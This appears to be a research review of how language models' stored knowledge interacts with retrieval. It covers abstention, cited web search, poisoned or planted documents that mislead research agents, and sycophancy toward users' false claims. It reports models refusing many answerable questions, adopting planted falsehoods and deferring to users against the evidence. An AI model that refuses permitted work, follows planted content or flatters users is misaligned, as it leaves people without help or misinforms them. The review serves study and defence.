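
The correlation between closed-book accuracy and the average score across the four answerable categories is 0.36 in English and −0.01 in Japanese. Without Claude Sonnet 4, the English correlation falls to 0.01. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered about twice as many FACTS questions from memory as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Flash did at least as well in every category.

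With only eight models, the 95% interval for the English correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.85, so a real relationship could easily go undetected. The categories are also small. The percentages imply that Integration has 12 questions, so one answer changes a score by about eight points. Still, these results give no sign that models with better recall read unfamiliar documents better.

Much weaker models used retrieved documents less well. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40% across the four English categories, compared with 62% for Llama 3.3 70B and 83% for GPT-5. General ability probably explains this, since the larger models are better at reasoning as well as recall.

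Many errors had little to do with knowledge of the world. On a question about the prices of three meeting rooms, models overlooked a note that applied to only one room. They also struggled with merged table cells, and almost every model failed when a large table had been split into several passages, even though the team had repeated the column headings. The rail company could therefore gain more by keeping each fare table in a single passage than by switching to a model with a higher closed-book score.

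### When the documents don't contain the answer

If a passenger asks whether she can take a surfboard on the train and none of the retrieved passages mentions surfboards, the assistant ought to say that it can't find the rule. Itai and colleagues told models to abstain in such cases, and most did so on 80–95% of the questions that lacked reliable evidence. When models didn't abstain, they often gave a plausible answer that no document supported.

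Larger models within a family usually abstained more reliably. In English, the abstention rate rose from 82% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for GPT-5 mini and 93% for GPT-5, and from 83% for Llama 3.1 8B to 92% for Llama 3.3 70B. The two Gemini models tied. But o3, one of the best models on answerable questions, abstained only 83% of the time, about the same as Llama 3.1 8B.

A high abstention score does not always show good judgment. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest, at 97%, but it also declined 37% of the English questions it had enough evidence to answer, which largely explains its low scores in the other categories. GPT-5 correctly abstained slightly less often, at 93%, but it declined only 9% of the answerable questions, so it was much better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

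On the Japanese versions of the same answerable questions, Claude Sonnet 4 declined only 15%. Changing the language evidently made it much less cautious, even though the evidence it needed was the same. The models that declined most often on the closed-book FACTS questions also tended to abstain more here, with a rank correlation of 0.67 in English and 0.56 in Japanese. Eight models are too few to be sure, but the pattern fits the earlier evidence that abstaining is partly a general tendency of a model.

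Newer models seem to do well on at least one simple form of this test. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, August 2026) reports how often models avoided inventing evidence for a metric that did not appear in a long document. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 98.1% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 96.6% and Kimi K2.6 on 94.6%, but Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on only 81.4%. This is a consultancy's own test of one narrow skill, so it is weak evidence of how models handle documents that nearly answer a question.

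### Web search and cited claims

*HalluHard* (2026) tests a harder task, where models must support what they write with citations. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, and a simulated user follows each with two more. For the first three subjects, an automated judge finds the cited source and checks whether it supports the claim. The error rate is the share of checked claims that fail. For coding, it is the share of responses with a faulty installation step, import or function call. *HalluHard* calls both figures hallucination rates, but neither measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

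Two models took the test both with and without web search:

| | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | With search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

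Search lowered the average error rate by 16 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 30 for Opus 4.5. The rate rose by two or three points for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Opus on coding, but these increases could easily be due to chance, because the benchmark checked at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses in each subject.

GPT-5.2 made fewer errors than Opus without search but more with it, which shows that retrieval can reverse a ranking as well as narrow a gap. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, and each used its own developer's search tool, so the result may reflect differences between the tools as well as the models.

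On the research questions, the errors that remained with search were usually claims attributed to real sources that didn't contain them. Search reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. But the cited source failed to support the claim in 51.6% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 29.5% for Opus.

Whether the models could open their sources may explain part of this difference. They couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, while Opus cited more encyclopedias. GPT-5.2 may therefore have chosen more authoritative sources that it was less able to read. A closed-book test doesn't measure how a model chooses sources or whether it can open them, though both affect the result.

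Knowledge and general ability seemed to help when models had no search tool. Average error rates fell from 85.1% for GPT-5 nano to 75.9% for GPT-5 mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. Among the Claude 4.5 models, they fell from 79.5% for Haiku to 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus. The paper doesn't give results with search for the smaller models, so we can't tell how much search would have narrowed these gaps.

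### What a model needs to know in order to search

A model still needs some knowledge to use a retriever. Suppose a passenger writes that her first train was late, she missed the second, and the company now wants her to buy a new ticket. A useful search might include "missed connection" and "through ticket", neither of which she used. A model that knows these terms is more likely to find the rule that applies. However, in many RAG systems a separate small model writes the query, so the answering model's knowledge doesn't help at this step.

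The model also has to judge whether a passage applies. For example, a rule about missed connections may cover only journeys on a single ticket, and the model has to understand that it then doesn't apply to someone with two separate tickets. A general understanding of how tickets and contracts work helps here, but a test of obscure names and dates hardly measures it. Earlier studies reviewed by Cao and colleagues found that irrelevant text distracts models more when its subject is similar to the question's, and one found that adding random documents could improve accuracy.

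A model that decides when to search needs to recognize which facts it doesn't know. Suppose the model that knows 70% of the answers has the same good retriever as before, but searches for only 30% of the questions. If it chooses exactly those it would have got wrong, its accuracy is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.855, or almost 96%. That is better than searching every time, because bad search results can't mislead it on questions it would have got right. If it chooses at random instead, its accuracy is only about 77%.

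Cao and colleagues found that models differed widely in how often they chose to search. In one setup, Claude and Gemini models searched for over 99% of the questions, Qwen3-4B for 87% and GPT-5 for only 33%. GPT-5 may have known many of the answers, since several of the datasets ask about facts in Wikipedia. Yet the GPT and Qwen models became less accurate and less robust when they could choose whether to search. Cao and colleagues suspect that merely describing the search tool in the prompt disturbed these models' answers, so too little searching may not fully explain the decline.

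*HalluHard* offers a possible reason why models misjudge what they know. In a separate test of 350 short questions, models usually abstained when asked about invented artworks and research papers, but often guessed about real but obscure ones. The paper proposes that the training text contains enough about an obscure work to prompt a guess, but too little to make the guess reliable. If so, learning more could sometimes make a model less likely to search, because it would have more partly learned facts to guess from.

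Extra reasoning doesn't consistently solve this problem. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more when it reasoned first, particularly on obscure subjects, but the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less.

The rail company can avoid relying on this judgment by having its software search before every answer. Most of the models that Cao and colleagues tested had the best combination of accuracy and robustness when a search was required and they received the documents as the search tool's output. The Claude models benefited from this format, but the Qwen and GPT models did worse when they could skip the search, so the engineers would need to test the arrangement with the model they plan to use.

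## Whether knowing the answer protects against a false document

A model that knows the right answer may notice when a document is false. But its memory can also be wrong, so it has to weigh the document against what it remembers.

### How far a model should trust a document

Suppose a model's memory gives answer A a probability of 0.8 and answer B a probability of 0.05, and a retrieved document says B. Suppose also that documents are right 90% of the time and that their errors spread evenly over ten alternatives. If B is true, the document says B with a probability of 0.9. If A is true, it says B with a probability of only 0.1/10, or 0.01. The odds are then

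$$\frac{P(B\mid\text{document})}{P(A\mid\text{document})}=\frac{0.05\times0.9}{0.8\times0.01}\approx5.6$$

The model should answer B, although it was fairly sure of A, because an honestly written document would be unlikely to give B if B were wrong.

An attacker changes this, because a planted document says B whether or not B is true. If there is a 20% chance that someone planted the document, the probability of seeing B when A is true rises from 0.01 to 0.208 (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01), so the model should keep its own answer.

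| Memory's probability for A | For B | Chance that someone planted B | Better answer | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0% | B | 5.6 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 20% | A | 3.6 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 20% | B | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0% | A | 11 to 1 |

In the first case, A becomes more likely than B once the chance that the document was planted passes about 5%. Honest errors can have a similar effect if they all give the same wrong answer. If every wrong leaflet repeats last year's rule, the document says B with a probability of 0.1 when A is true, and A is favored by 1.8 to 1 even without an attacker.

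So knowledge should help, but how much a model should trust a document also depends on where the document came from, which the model often can't tell. The rail company controls its own collection of rules, but anyone can edit some pages on the open web. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examines agents that search the web repeatedly and write up what they find. These agents kept drawing on the same publicly editable pages, so a short text added to one such page could influence the answers to many users' questions.

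### Facts that a model knows well or barely knows

Real models seem to resist a false document more when they are surer of the answer. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gave six models nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. Each question came with a passage containing the answer. The team changed that answer by multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, or replacing names with similar, invented or absurd ones.

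For models that reveal their token probabilities, the team measured the probability the model assigned to its own answer before it saw a passage. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the model became between 1 and 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow the passage, depending on the subject. From the least to the most confident answers, that adds up to a drop of about 10 points in one subject and 45 in another, so confidence gives real but far from complete protection.

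A newer test uses only questions the model can answer without help. In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote 959 multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. One kind asks for a state's minimum wage on a given date. For each question they prepared two misleading sentences that support the same wrong answer, which they call the lure. One sentence is true but out of scope, such as California's minimum wage in 2016 when the question is about 2015. The other is false and gives the 2016 figure as the wage for 2015.

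On questions that six open-weight models had answered correctly unaided, the true but out-of-scope sentence led them to choose the lure 29.3% of the time on average, and the false sentence led them to choose it 75.4% of the time. Knowing the answer evidently didn't protect the models from the false sentence in most cases.

However, choosing correctly among a few options is weak evidence that a model knows the answer. The smallest Qwen3 model in the test got 40% right. If it had guessed among the four substantive options whenever it didn't know, about half of those correct answers would have been luck. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by asking 200 of the questions again with the options in different orders. Only 62% of the correct answers stayed correct in all three orders. Firmer knowledge helped somewhat, as the false sentence misled the models on 55% of these questions, compared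 with 71% of all the questions they had got right once.

Models with similar knowledge can also differ greatly in how well they resist false documents. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' answers to health questions agreed with medical evidence. They used 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other remedies, such as duct tape for warts. Each prompt contained one document. Some were real web pages that assessors had labeled helpful or harmful. Others were written by a language model that had been given only the question and the wrong conclusion to argue for.

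| Document in the prompt | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Helpful web page | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Harmful web page | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| Written to argue for the wrong answer | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

These are the shares of answers that agreed with the evidence when the question was neutrally worded. Without a document, the models did about equally well on both sets of questions. With a harmful web page, they did 30 to 40 percentage points better on COVID-19 than on other remedies. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models more heavily against pandemic misinformation. A model that has often seen a false claim together with its rebuttal may recognize the claim, whereas one that has only learned that duct tape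 doesn't cure warts has not learned how to rebut a well-argued article saying it does. The two sets also used different documents, so the false COVID-19 pages may have been less convincing.

### Models that know more don't always resist more

The ClashEval results can also be compared across models. The table gives each model's accuracy without a passage, then how it responded to a wrong passage after answering correctly on its own. The last column shows how often it accepted a correct passage after first answering wrongly. The paper doesn't report overall accuracy without a passage for Claude Sonnet and Gemini, but it can be calculated from their scores on the six subjects.

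| Model (2024 versions) | Right unaided | Kept its right answer | Adopted the false answer | Answered something else | Accepted a true correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.7% | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| Claude Opus | 46.3% | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.4% | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 34.0% | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 24.7% | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
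| Llama 3 (small) | 22.8% | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus knew almost the same share of the answers, but GPT-4o adopted the false answer in the document about twice as often. GPT-4o overrode correct knowledge over 60% of the time, and only GPT-3.5 did worse. Wu and colleagues summarize their results by giving that figure for models in general.

Claude Opus also accepted true corrections as readily as GPT-4o did. This is some evidence against the view that the abilities conflict, which predicts that a model good at rejecting false documents will also reject true ones.

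Across the six models, unaided accuracy has a correlation of 0.53 with keeping the right answer but only −0.18 with adopting the false one. The two measures differ because small models often gave a third answer that matched neither their memory nor the passage. Llama 3, for example, adopted the false answer less often than GPT-4o but also kept the right answer less often. Six models are too few for either correlation to be strong evidence, but a reader comparing two studies needs to know which measure each one uses.

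The MisleadQA results run against the supporting view more clearly:

| Model | Right unaided, of 959 | Chose the lure, true but out-of-scope text | Chose the lure, false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 388 | 18.3% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 454 | 17.4% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 512 | 24.6% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 445 | 26.1% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 494 | 16.4% | 77.9% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 463 | 72.8% | 76.7% |

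The models that knew more answers were more likely to replace them with the false text's answers, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of the reason may be that a larger model's extra correct answers are on harder questions that it knows less firmly, which would make it look more easily misled than it is. This can't be the whole explanation, because among the three Qwen3 models, the number of known questions on which the model avoided the false answer fell with model size, from about 141 to 132 to 75. If the larger models had held on to the same easy facts and only added shaky ones, that number wouldn't have fallen.

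A given model resists false documents more when its knowledge is firmer, but within the Qwen3 family the better-informed models resist less. Greater deference to documents canceled the benefit of greater knowledge in the invented models A, B and C, and it seems to more than cancel it in the Qwen3 models.

*When Context Misleads* found lower resistance in larger models, also within the Qwen3 family, but it tested false rules instead of false facts. In one of its 3,500 questions, the user presents a personal theory of mechanics in which force equals mass times final velocity divided by time, and works through three examples. The user then asks for the actual net force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 meters per second in 3 seconds. The theory gives 24 newtons and real physics gives 8. The score is the share of correct answers among those that match either the false rule or reality.

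As the Qwen3 base models (models without post-training) grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, their scores on a standard test of learning from examples rose from 44.9% to 72.3%, but their share of real answers fell from 27.6% to 24.1%. This downward trend is weak, since nearly all of the fall came between the 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 27.5%, and the largest. It is safer to conclude that the largest model, 23 times the size of the smallest, was no better at telling that a rule was false.

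The ranking of frontier models is also hard to explain by ability alone:

| Model | Real answers, among those matching reality or the false rule |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 42.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.6% |

Five of the six models beat every Qwen3 base model, so something about newer or larger models does help. But Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse than the smallest Qwen3 base model, even though it surely knows the secondary-school physics better. In this test the user supplies the false rule, so the result may reflect willingness to go along with users as much as trust in documents.

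### How plausible the falsehood is

Studies disagree partly because they use different falsehoods. Wu and colleagues found that models followed a passage less often the further its answer was from the truth. A model might accept "Rob Greene" in place of "Bob Green" but not "Blob Lawnface", and might accept a drug dose 1.2 times the correct one more readily than a dose 10 times the correct one. Even a doubled dose can be dangerous, so the errors a model accepts aren't necessarily harmless.

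In the health study, the way the false document was written mattered at least as much as which model answered. GPT-4.1 agreed with the evidence on 34.5% of the general health questions when it was given a helpful page whose facts a language model had inverted, but on 4.4% when the language model had written an article from scratch to argue for the wrong answer. Amirshahi and colleagues think the articles written from scratch are more fluent and persuasive because the language model doesn't have to work around an existing text.

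A falsehood is also easier to catch when it doesn't fit the text around it. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, replaced the answer in a real passage with another name, date or number of the same type and placed the passage among four that didn't contain the answer. Three small models abstained on 82% of the questions that needed several linked facts, but on only 52% of the simple ones. Setiawan suggests that a swapped name often breaks a chain of facts, and that a model may detect the break without already knowing the right name.

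Checking whether a text is true won't catch one that is true but out of scope. When Wang and colleagues asked models in a separate request whether such a sentence applied to the question, the models correctly said no only 62% of the time. Even on the known questions where a model had recognized the mismatch, it chose the lure 20% of the time. Last year's refund rule is such a text, so it could mislead the rail company's assistant without any attacker.

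*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found a similar gap between recognizing a problem and acting on it in models that do their own research. Other models consistently identified a set of planted documents as misleading when asked to check them, but research agents could still adopt the documents' conclusions during a long investigation. How often they did so depended on how authoritative the source appeared and on the style of presentation. Adding more planted documents after the first made little difference.

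### Whether the prompt tells the model to trust the text

Many RAG prompts instruct the model to answer only from the supplied documents. A model that repeats a false claim from those documents is then following its instructions.

Setiawan's models had this instruction. Of the 2,350 answers they gave when the evidence was misleading, 59.6% repeated the planted name, date or number, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and only 4.3% were right. The models had little stored knowledge to lose, since without documents they answered only 12% of the same questions correctly. The experiment mainly shows that a model can't recognize a plausible falsehood on a subject it doesn't know, such as the rail company's refund rules.

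When explicitly told to abstain if the context was insufficient, the same models answered at most 1% of questions whose documents contained no answer, but 41.6% when the documents contained a false one. The instruction covers only insufficient context, and a false passage contains enough information to answer the question.

Instructing a model to follow a document can make it repeat a false claim, even about a fact it knows very well. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) told four models to use a relevant document even if it conflicted with what they knew. The questions covered simple facts, such as a country's capital or who wrote a book. If the document said that the capital of France is Tokyo, the models were supposed to answer "Tokyo" and name the document as their source. They followed the instruction in at least 92% of the runs with false documents. When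 the document was about something else, the models almost always gave the right capital, so their false answers did not come from a lack of knowledge.

The opposite instruction can lead a model to use its own knowledge again. In *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) added five false passages per question to a large collection of Wikipedia text and gave models the top ten search results. They used a neutral prompt and a skeptical prompt, in which they told the model to judge the passages critically and rely on its own judgment if they seemed wrong. The scores measure how closely the words of each answer match the correct one. The last column shows results for the neutral prompt with a different search program.

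| Model | Neutral prompt | Skeptical prompt | Neutral prompt, better retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 75.9 | 85.4 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 67.7 | 83.0 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 53.2 | 59.3 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4 | 44.9 | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40.8 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.7 | 28.1 | 41.9 |

Prompting for skepticism raised GPT-4's score by 25 points and GPT-4o's by 15 but slightly lowered GPT-3.5's. Letting a model use its own judgment helps only if that judgment is good. The better retriever, which returned fewer of the planted passages, raised the scores of all six models, including Llama 3 8B's by 17 points. For a company using a small model, cleaning up the search results therefore seems more worthwhile than rewording the prompt.

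In the same study, telling models to trust the passages completely made little difference when the passages were reliable and did considerable harm when they were false. The skeptical prompt did little harm when the passages were reliable, but this may not hold for private documents. The questions in the study covered general knowledge that strong models often have already. With private documents, a model told to rely on its own judgment might reject a correct but surprising rule.

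Wang and colleagues tried a third kind of instruction, which told models to answer only from text that applied to the question, not to correct it from outside knowledge, and to abstain if the text was missing or contradictory. When given only the true but out-of-scope sentence, the models chose the lure 15.1% of the time instead of 29.3%, mostly because they abstained, and their share of correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. They were following the instruction, which required them to abstain here. But the result shows that models can be misled less often without using their knowledge any better.

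### Why stronger models seem to resist more in some studies

The studies differ in several ways at once, which makes their results easier to reconcile than the headline figures suggest.

| Study | Task | What the prompt says about the text | Falsehood | Stronger or larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Short answers from ten passages | Neutral, or be skeptical | Passages built around a wrong answer | Do better, especially when told to be skeptical |
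| Wu and colleagues | Short answers from one passage | Standard RAG prompt | One altered detail | No consistent pattern |
| Amirshahi and colleagues | Health questions | RAG prompt | Whole articles | Almost all models fail on general health |
| Wang and colleagues | Multiple choice without written reasoning | Nothing | One false sentence | Larger Qwen3 models do worse |
| *When Context Misleads* | Applying or rejecting a rule | The user believes the rule | A rule with worked examples | Slightly worse within Qwen3, mixed at the frontier |

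Stronger models look most resistant when the prompt suggests the text may be wrong and the questions are about things they know. Even then, some of their lead comes from the scoring. Su and colleagues report the final quality of answers, and a model that knows more starts with more right answers. It could therefore score higher than a weaker model even if both abandon the same proportion of their right answers.

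When the prompt favors the text or doesn't say whether to trust it, a more capable model can be easier to mislead. It is better at finding the answer in a passage and at working out a rule from examples, and developers have rewarded it for using what it finds. The models in *When Context Misleads* were misled mostly through their skill at learning from examples. Removing the worked examples raised the share of real answers by an average of 30 percentage points, while removing the statement of the false theory raised it by only 8.

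Most of these tests used small models or gave them no chance to reason, but more elaborate systems seem vulnerable too. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested research agents that could search for truthful records and compare them. The only change it made was to add one plausible document that directly stated a conflicting answer. Four models that had done well without the document lost 66 to 88 percentage points of accuracy. They often didn't gather and reconcile the records when a ready-made answer was available. These tasks depend more on checking evidence than on recall, so the results don't show that the agents abandoned facts they knew. They do make it doubtful that general ability automatically brings resistance to false documents.

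### When true and false documents arrive together

If the retriever also returns a true passage, that can undo some of the damage from a misleading one. Wang and colleagues gave models the correct sentence alongside each misleading one. Models then chose the wrong answer suggested by out-of-scope text only 0.9% of the time, but they still chose the one suggested by a false sentence 21.0% of the time.

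The false sentence succeeded far more often when it came first (38.1% of cases) than when the correct one did (3.9%). Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, also found that seven models consistently favored earlier evidence. But GPT-4.1 showed no such preference on the health questions, where the helpful document worked slightly better when it came second. Engineers can't rely on a fixed rule about where to put the most trusted passage, so they would have to test the order with the chosen model.

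One helpful document alongside the most persuasive false health articles only partly restored GPT-4.1's agreement with the evidence. On general health questions whose wording matched the evidence, agreement rose from 1.7% to 39–45%. It was usually close to 100% when eight of the ten passages were helpful, and about 4% when eight were persuasive falsehoods. A model that weighed the passages against firm knowledge would have been less sensitive to these proportions. GPT-4.1 seems to have largely followed the majority of the passages, even though it could correctly answer nearly nine in ten of the neutrally worded questions without documents.

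Just adding more text is less dependable. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o adopted the false answer 38% of the time with four extra documents, down from 58%, but with the extra documents Claude Opus made more mistakes when the original passage was correct. In the experiments by Su and colleagues, ordinary passages barely reduced the effect of one false passage. The ordinary passages were often only loosely related to the question, so they provided little evidence against the false one.

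### What happens inside the model

*When Context Misleads* looked for the parts of a model that settle a conflict between memory and context. It compared the internal activity of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters with and without the misleading examples, and identified neurons in the later layers that became more active with the examples and pushed the output towards the false answer. Resetting these neurons to their activity without the examples shifted the model's preference towards the real answer, and the shift grew with the number of neurons reset, from 5 to 20 to 50. Resetting comparable random neurons had almost no effect.

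This suggests that the right answer remains available while a later process favors the context. However, the team looked for such neurons only in the later layers, so the experiment can't show that the conflict is resolved there.

Other work also describes the choice between sources as adjustable separately from the facts a model knows. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which researchers trained models to switch between context and memory, and found that a single direction in one layer's activity controlled the choice. If ordinary models have such a direction, post-training could shift them toward either source without adding or removing any knowledge. That would explain how two models as well informed as GPT-4o and Claude Opus could behave so differently.

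The controls may not be stable, however. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier findings on attention heads, the components that move information between words. Some heads seemed to favor the context and others memory, but they could swap roles after a slight change in how much the two conflicted. A fix that targets one component might therefore work on one kind of falsehood and fail on another.

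Afendulev and colleagues studied what determines a model's reply when a user asks where its answer came from. As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for each word in a cache and uses them to produce later words. The team gave a model a document and let it answer a question, then removed or replaced the stored results for the document before asking about the source. This never changed the reply. When they copied in the stored results for the question and answer from a run with a different document, the reply followed that run every time.

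The model was therefore drawing on a trace left while it was answering, rather than rereading the document to see whether it supported the answer. That is encouraging, since the trace could carry information about how the model actually produced the answer. But the team kept only runs in which the model had first given the expected answer and the expected source, so the experiment doesn't establish how often such reports are accurate. It also doesn't show whether the source was right. When a model correctly reports that it took an answer from a document, the user has a reason to check the document but not to believe it.

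### Using memory as a check

If a model can answer a question correctly on its own but follows a false document instead, software outside the model can compare the two answers. Wu and colleagues tried this by asking each question with and without the passage. They kept the answer with the higher confidence relative to the model's other answers under the same condition.

This check raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% on questions split evenly between those where only the model was right and those where only the passage was. The model followed false passages about 21% of the time instead of 61%, but it also kept its own wrong answer about 17% of the time instead of 4%. By these figures, the check improves accuracy only if the model's memory is right in more than about a quarter of such disagreements. With an ordinary collection of reliable documents, it could easily lower accuracy.

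When memory is poor, the check also blocks many answers based on good passages, as Setiawan's small models show. The software abstained if the answers with and without documents disagreed and the model was confident in its memory. This cut the share of misleading questions that the models answered from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also cut the share they answered when all the passages were good from 79.3% to 33.4%.

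Training may help models better balance resisting misleading context with learning from valid examples. *When Context Misleads* trained models on matched examples in which a demonstrated rule either did or did not apply to the question. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of real answers rose from 20.5% to 43.3%, and its score for learning from valid examples rose from 64.3% to 69.3%. The Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters also improved on both, but the one with 4 billion became no more resistant. These gains are further evidence that the two abilities don't have to conflict.

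The rail company should choose its checks according to the question. The model's memory is almost useless for the company's refund rules, so comparing documents with it would mostly reject correct ones. For these rules, the company is better off controlling who can edit the collection and deleting rules when they expire. When the cleaner asks about mixing bleach and descaler, a capable model very likely knows the answer, and following a false page could injure someone. For questions about chemical safety, the engineers could reasonably have the software compare the model's answer from memory with the answer in the document and pass any disagreement to a person.

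## Whether knowing the answer protects against a user's false claims

A false claim can also come from the user. The model then has to weigh the claim against its memory, much as it would with a false document, but it may also have learned to please the user. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with a user against the evidence.

The depot cleaner could state his mistake outright ("bleach and descaler are safe together"). He could take it for granted by asking how long to leave the mixture on, in which case the assistant has to raise a point he didn't ask about. Or he could repeat it after the assistant has disagreed, perhaps adding that his supervisor mixes the two every week, and the assistant then has to stand by its answer. A model that answers correctly when asked directly about the chemistry could still fail in either of the last two cases.

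### Correcting claims about health, finance and law

*AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 prompts that each confidently state a falsehood, such as "As we know, drinking milk protects against prostate cancer", and then ask a question on a related subject. Half the prompts concern health, a quarter finance and a quarter law, with equal numbers of basic and advanced prompts in each field. GPT-5-mini judged whether a reader of the response would realize that the claim was false, so a response that ignored the claim failed. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 90–95% of a sample.

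| Model | Corrected the claim, all 400 questions | Corrected the claim, 225 remaining questions | Unusable responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 69.3% | 85.5% | 77 |
| Qwen3 30B | 78.2% | 87.5% | 40 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 73.3% | 94.7% | 94 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.0% | 74.9% | 7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 71.5% | 76.8% | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 91.4% | 0 |

Unusable responses, such as empty ones or repetitions of the question, count as failures in the first column of scores. The second column leaves out the 175 questions on which at least one model gave such a response. Leaving them out moves the largest Qwen model from third place to first. The remaining questions are probably not much easier, since GPT-5's score barely changed.

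Larger Qwen models did better on the remaining questions, but GPT-OSS gained only two points from a sixfold increase in size. Qwen3 4B beat GPT-OSS 120B by nearly nine points, although the larger model almost certainly stores more facts.

On the full set, the average score fell from 79.5% on basic health questions to 64.7% on advanced ones, and from 91.7% to 71.7% in finance, as we would expect if knowledge protects a model and the advanced facts are less familiar. But in law, the average rose from 70.0% to 76.0%. Szelestey and colleagues suggest that legal myths are common in training text, in which case models may have learned the wrong answers to some of the basic questions.

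The benchmark doesn't include questions about the same facts without the false claim, so its results can't show whether a model accepted a claim because it didn't know the answer or because it deferred to the user. The team did compare Qwen3 30B's long answers with and without the claims, and found almost the same number of correct facts per answer (7.70 and 7.65). But that count covers the whole answer and doesn't show whether the model knew the disputed fact.

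Some failures probably had little to do with missing knowledge. None of the six models corrected a false claim that the cash-to-revenue ratio is a common measure of solvency. The question that followed was about a different ratio, so a model could answer it correctly without mentioning the claim.

### The same falsehood in five framings

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) kept the facts fixed and varied how the user brought up a falsehood. They gave Italian prompts about 25 well-known facts to Minerva-7B, a small model trained on roughly equal amounts of Italian and English text.

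| How the prompt introduces the falsehood | Errors, of 25 |
|---|---|
| Takes it for granted | 18 |
| Appeals to what everybody knows | 4 |
| Cites an invented source | 3 |
| States it outright | 3 |
| Asks a leading question | 1 |

In one prompt of the first kind, the user asks for the population of London and calls it the capital of France. Minerva got at least 21 of the 25 facts right in each of the other framings, so it must have learned most of the facts it failed to use here.

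Davide and Collovà also looked for the correct name inside the model. In 25 of the 29 errors, the correct name was among the ten words that the model's internal state pointed to most strongly at some point in the later layers. Removing the component of that state associated with the false name while the model wrote its answer corrected 11 of the 25 answers and made 3 worse. Removing a random component corrected none. The presence of the correct name is weaker evidence than the corrections, since a mention of France's capital could activate "Paris" by association alone.

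The experiment has a flaw that affects its main comparison. Davide and Collovà describe the question as identical in all five framings, but in their list of prompts, 19 of the 25 that take the falsehood for granted ask about something else, such as a population or a date. The scoring seems to require the correct name, so a model that accurately gave London's population would still be marked wrong. The 18 errors therefore partly measure how rarely Minerva corrects a falsehood it wasn't asked about. Failing to correct one would still be serious if the cleaner asked how long to leave his mixture on.

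The size of the effect may also be specific to this model. Davide and Collovà tested one model with 7 billion parameters, in one language, with one prompt for each fact and framing. GPT-5 corrected about nine in ten of the false claims in AdversaRiskQA, even though many were followed by a question about something else.

### After the model has given in

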